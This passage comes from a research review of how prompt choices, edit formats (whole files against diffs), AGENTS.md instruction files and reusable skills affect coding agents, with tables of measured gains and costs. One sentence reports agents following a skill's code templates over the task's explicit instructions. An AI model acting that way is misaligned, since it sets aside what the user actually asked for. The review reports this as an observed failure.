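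That 8.6-point gain is the best estimate of what dividing the work achieved, and it amounts to about eight of the 89 distinct problems. The paper also claims a lead of 3.8 points over the best single model, but that model, Claude Sonnet 4, worked on the full set of 540 tasks without test feedback.

SAFEdit's first attempts succeeded 51.2% of the time, so revision contributed 17.4 points. There is no score for GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt, so we can't tell whether the plan improved the first attempt. In the results table, neither the highlight nor the cursor position raised either system's score above its code-only score in any language. This contradicts Tarshish and colleagues' statement that both systems did worse with less context.

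### Whole files or diffs

A model can return an edit as a complete file or as a diff, which contains only the changes. For the page-count function from earlier, a diff that uses line numbers could be:

```diff
@@ -2 +2 @@
-    return items // size
+    return (items + size - 1) // size
```

The first line means the change replaces line 2. In a long file, a model can easily get that number wrong. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to use different formats and averaged their pass@1 scores over five editing tests. The model scored 57.1% with whole files and 14.1% to 37.7% with line-number diffs, including some whose prompts numbered the lines. Diffs that locate a change by the surrounding code scored 54.4%. Rewriting whole functions scored 57.3%, about the same as whole files.

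A diff doesn't always save many output tokens, because it has to repeat some old code to show where the change belongs. On 80 tasks with longer code, whole files averaged 648 tokens and function rewrites averaged 547. When Cheng and colleagues trained the model to choose whichever of the two was shorter, the average fell to 482 tokens with no loss of accuracy.

These results come from a small model that was trained on each format. For larger models, the best format may depend on the tool their developer trained them to use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, notes that Claude's edit tool searches for a piece of text and replaces it, while OpenAI's Codex applies patches. He reports a theory that Anthropic has trained its recent models specifically on its own tool, which would make them more likely to misuse other formats.

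*Model Harness*, a web page on edit formats, reproduces benchmark results from the developer Can Bölük comparing patches with a format in which the model refers to lines by short tags. The tags raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 46.9% to 55.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from 65.0% to 66.7%. One Grok model went from 6.7% to 68.3%, presumably because it could hardly write a valid patch. These figures are second-hand, but they give some reason to check for format errors before concluding that a model can't do a task.

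### Standing instructions for coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex read files, edit them and run commands in a loop. Programmers can give them a project's conventions in a file, often called AGENTS.md, instead of repeating examples in every prompt. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 438 bug fixes and new features.

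Files written by a model lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 points on one benchmark and 2 points on the other. Files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points, but a gap that large would appear by chance about 21% of the time. Both kinds increased the average cost by roughly a fifth. GPT-5.2 also used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens with them. Irrelevant text shortened reasoning in the experiments by Rodionov and colleagues, so these files may have lengthened it because they contain instructions to follow.

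The agents followed the file's instructions. They used the Python tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. A team that wants its agents to use `uv` therefore benefits from mentioning it in the file, even though a test of the finished code wouldn't detect the benefit. But project overviews did not help agents find the relevant files sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no clear effect on correctness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 either. But with at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. A context file might save time, though the evidence comes from only five tasks. One project's AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and with that warning Claude ran the full suite less often and finished in 2,066 seconds on average instead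 of 2,689.

### Reusable skills

A skill is a folder with instructions for one kind of work, sometimes with reference documents and scripts. The agent normally sees only each skill's name and description at first, and loads the rest if the skill seems relevant. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public software engineering skills, each on ten tasks written to suit it. Across 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%.

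Four skills raised scores significantly and two lowered them. With 98 tests at the 5% level, about five skills would reach significance even if none had any effect, so most of the six could be flukes. The largest gain, 17.7 points, has a plausible explanation, though, because that skill included instructions to use a configuration library that the tasks expected and that half of the runs without the skill never added. The worst skill lowered the score by 17.0 points. In some runs, agents followed a skill's code templates instead of the task's explicit instructions, much as they can follow a misleading worked example.

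*SkillsBench* (2026) reports a much larger average gain of 16.6 points across 18 combinations of model and agent software. Its tasks come from eight fields, and people selected the skills for each task. Agents without skills solved only about a third of the tasks, which left more for a skill to add. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, focused guidance raised scores by 18.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, while exhaustive documentation lowered them by 2.9.

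Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks in *SkillsBench*, but that isn't enough reason to remove them from those tasks. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) describes a rule that skips skills when an agent already does well without them. The rule seemed to improve results in old logs, but the improvement persisted after the researchers shuffled the labels for which runs had used a skill, so it must have come from noise.

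*Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) tested 31 web development skills with four models and included a control that most experiments on worked examples lack, an irrelevant text of the same length. The skills lowered the average success rate within two attempts by 1.3% to 4.2%. The irrelevant text caused most of the same drop in some models, so length was the problem there, while in others length made no difference and the skill's content caused the drop.

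### The effects side by side

The table gives changes in percentage points. The year is that of the study, and the models are often older.

| Choice | Change | Models and year | Metric | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worked example, refactoring | +0.2 to +3.7 | Five small models, 2025 | Tests passed | *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* |
| Revision after failed tests | +3.2 to +16.6 | The same five, 2025 | Tests passed | *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* |
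| Three fixed examples, changed requirements | +3.6 (median) | 19 models, 2024 | Tests passed | CodeEditorBench |
| "Let's think step by step", new code | −5.8 to about +1 | Five models, 2025 | Tests passed | Jin and colleagues |
| Four retrieved examples, optimisation | +42.5 | GPT-4, 2023 | Correct and at least 10% faster | Shypula and colleagues |
| Request to preserve the original code | +2.3 | 50 model settings, 2026 | Tests passed | Zhu and colleagues |
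| Five attempts instead of one | +28.8 | StarCoder2, 2024 | At least one passes | Cordeiro and colleagues |
| Type of refactoring named | +36.7 | GPT-4, 2024 | Intended refactoring found | Liu and colleagues |
| Highlighted code | −3.7 to +3.5 | Seven models, 2025 | Tests passed | Chi and colleagues |
| Cursor position added to highlight | −11.7 to +3.3 | Seven models, 2025 | Tests passed | Chi and colleagues |
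| High reasoning effort | −3.5 to +3.5 | Three models, 2026 | Tests passed | Chi and colleagues |
| First instead of tenth model | +10.9 | Leaderboard, 2026 | Tests passed | Chi and colleagues |
| Three agents instead of one | +8.6 | GPT-4.1, 2026 | Tests passed, with feedback | Tarshish and colleagues |
| Line-number diff instead of whole file | −43.0 to −19.4 | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, 2026 | Tests passed | Cheng and colleagues |
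| Developer-written instruction file | +2.4 | Four models, 2026 | Tests passed | Gloaguen and colleagues |
| Software engineering skill | +0.3 | Three models, 2026 | Share of checks passed | Han and colleagues |

The safest comparisons are between rows from the same experiment, such as the first two, or the four on EDIT-Bench. The rows on finding refactorings and speeding up code measure different things from the rest, so 36.7 points there can't be compared with 3.6 points on changed requirements. Revision, several attempts and the three agents all need tests. The loss from line-number diffs applies to a small model trained on them, and may be much smaller for a model whose developer built a tool around diffs.

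### What the gains cost

| Choice | Cost |
|---|---|
| Highlighted code | About 3% more input (a median of 138 tokens, in files of about 4,500) |
| Function rewrites instead of whole files | 16% fewer output tokens on longer code |
| Instruction file | About 20% more per task |
| Web development skills | 72% to 394% more for tokens |
| SAFEdit's three agents | Three to six model calls instead of one |
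| Revision after failed tests | Further calls, but only after a failure |

The last two rows differ more than they seem to, because retrying takes fewer model calls on average than SAFEdit. DeepSeek-Coder passed 70.6% of the refactoring tasks on its first attempt, so two retries for each failed task would add at most 0.6 calls per task on average. SAFEdit makes at least three calls, even for an edit that a single call would have got right. A programmer with good tests could start with one plain request and use the planner only when a retry fails.
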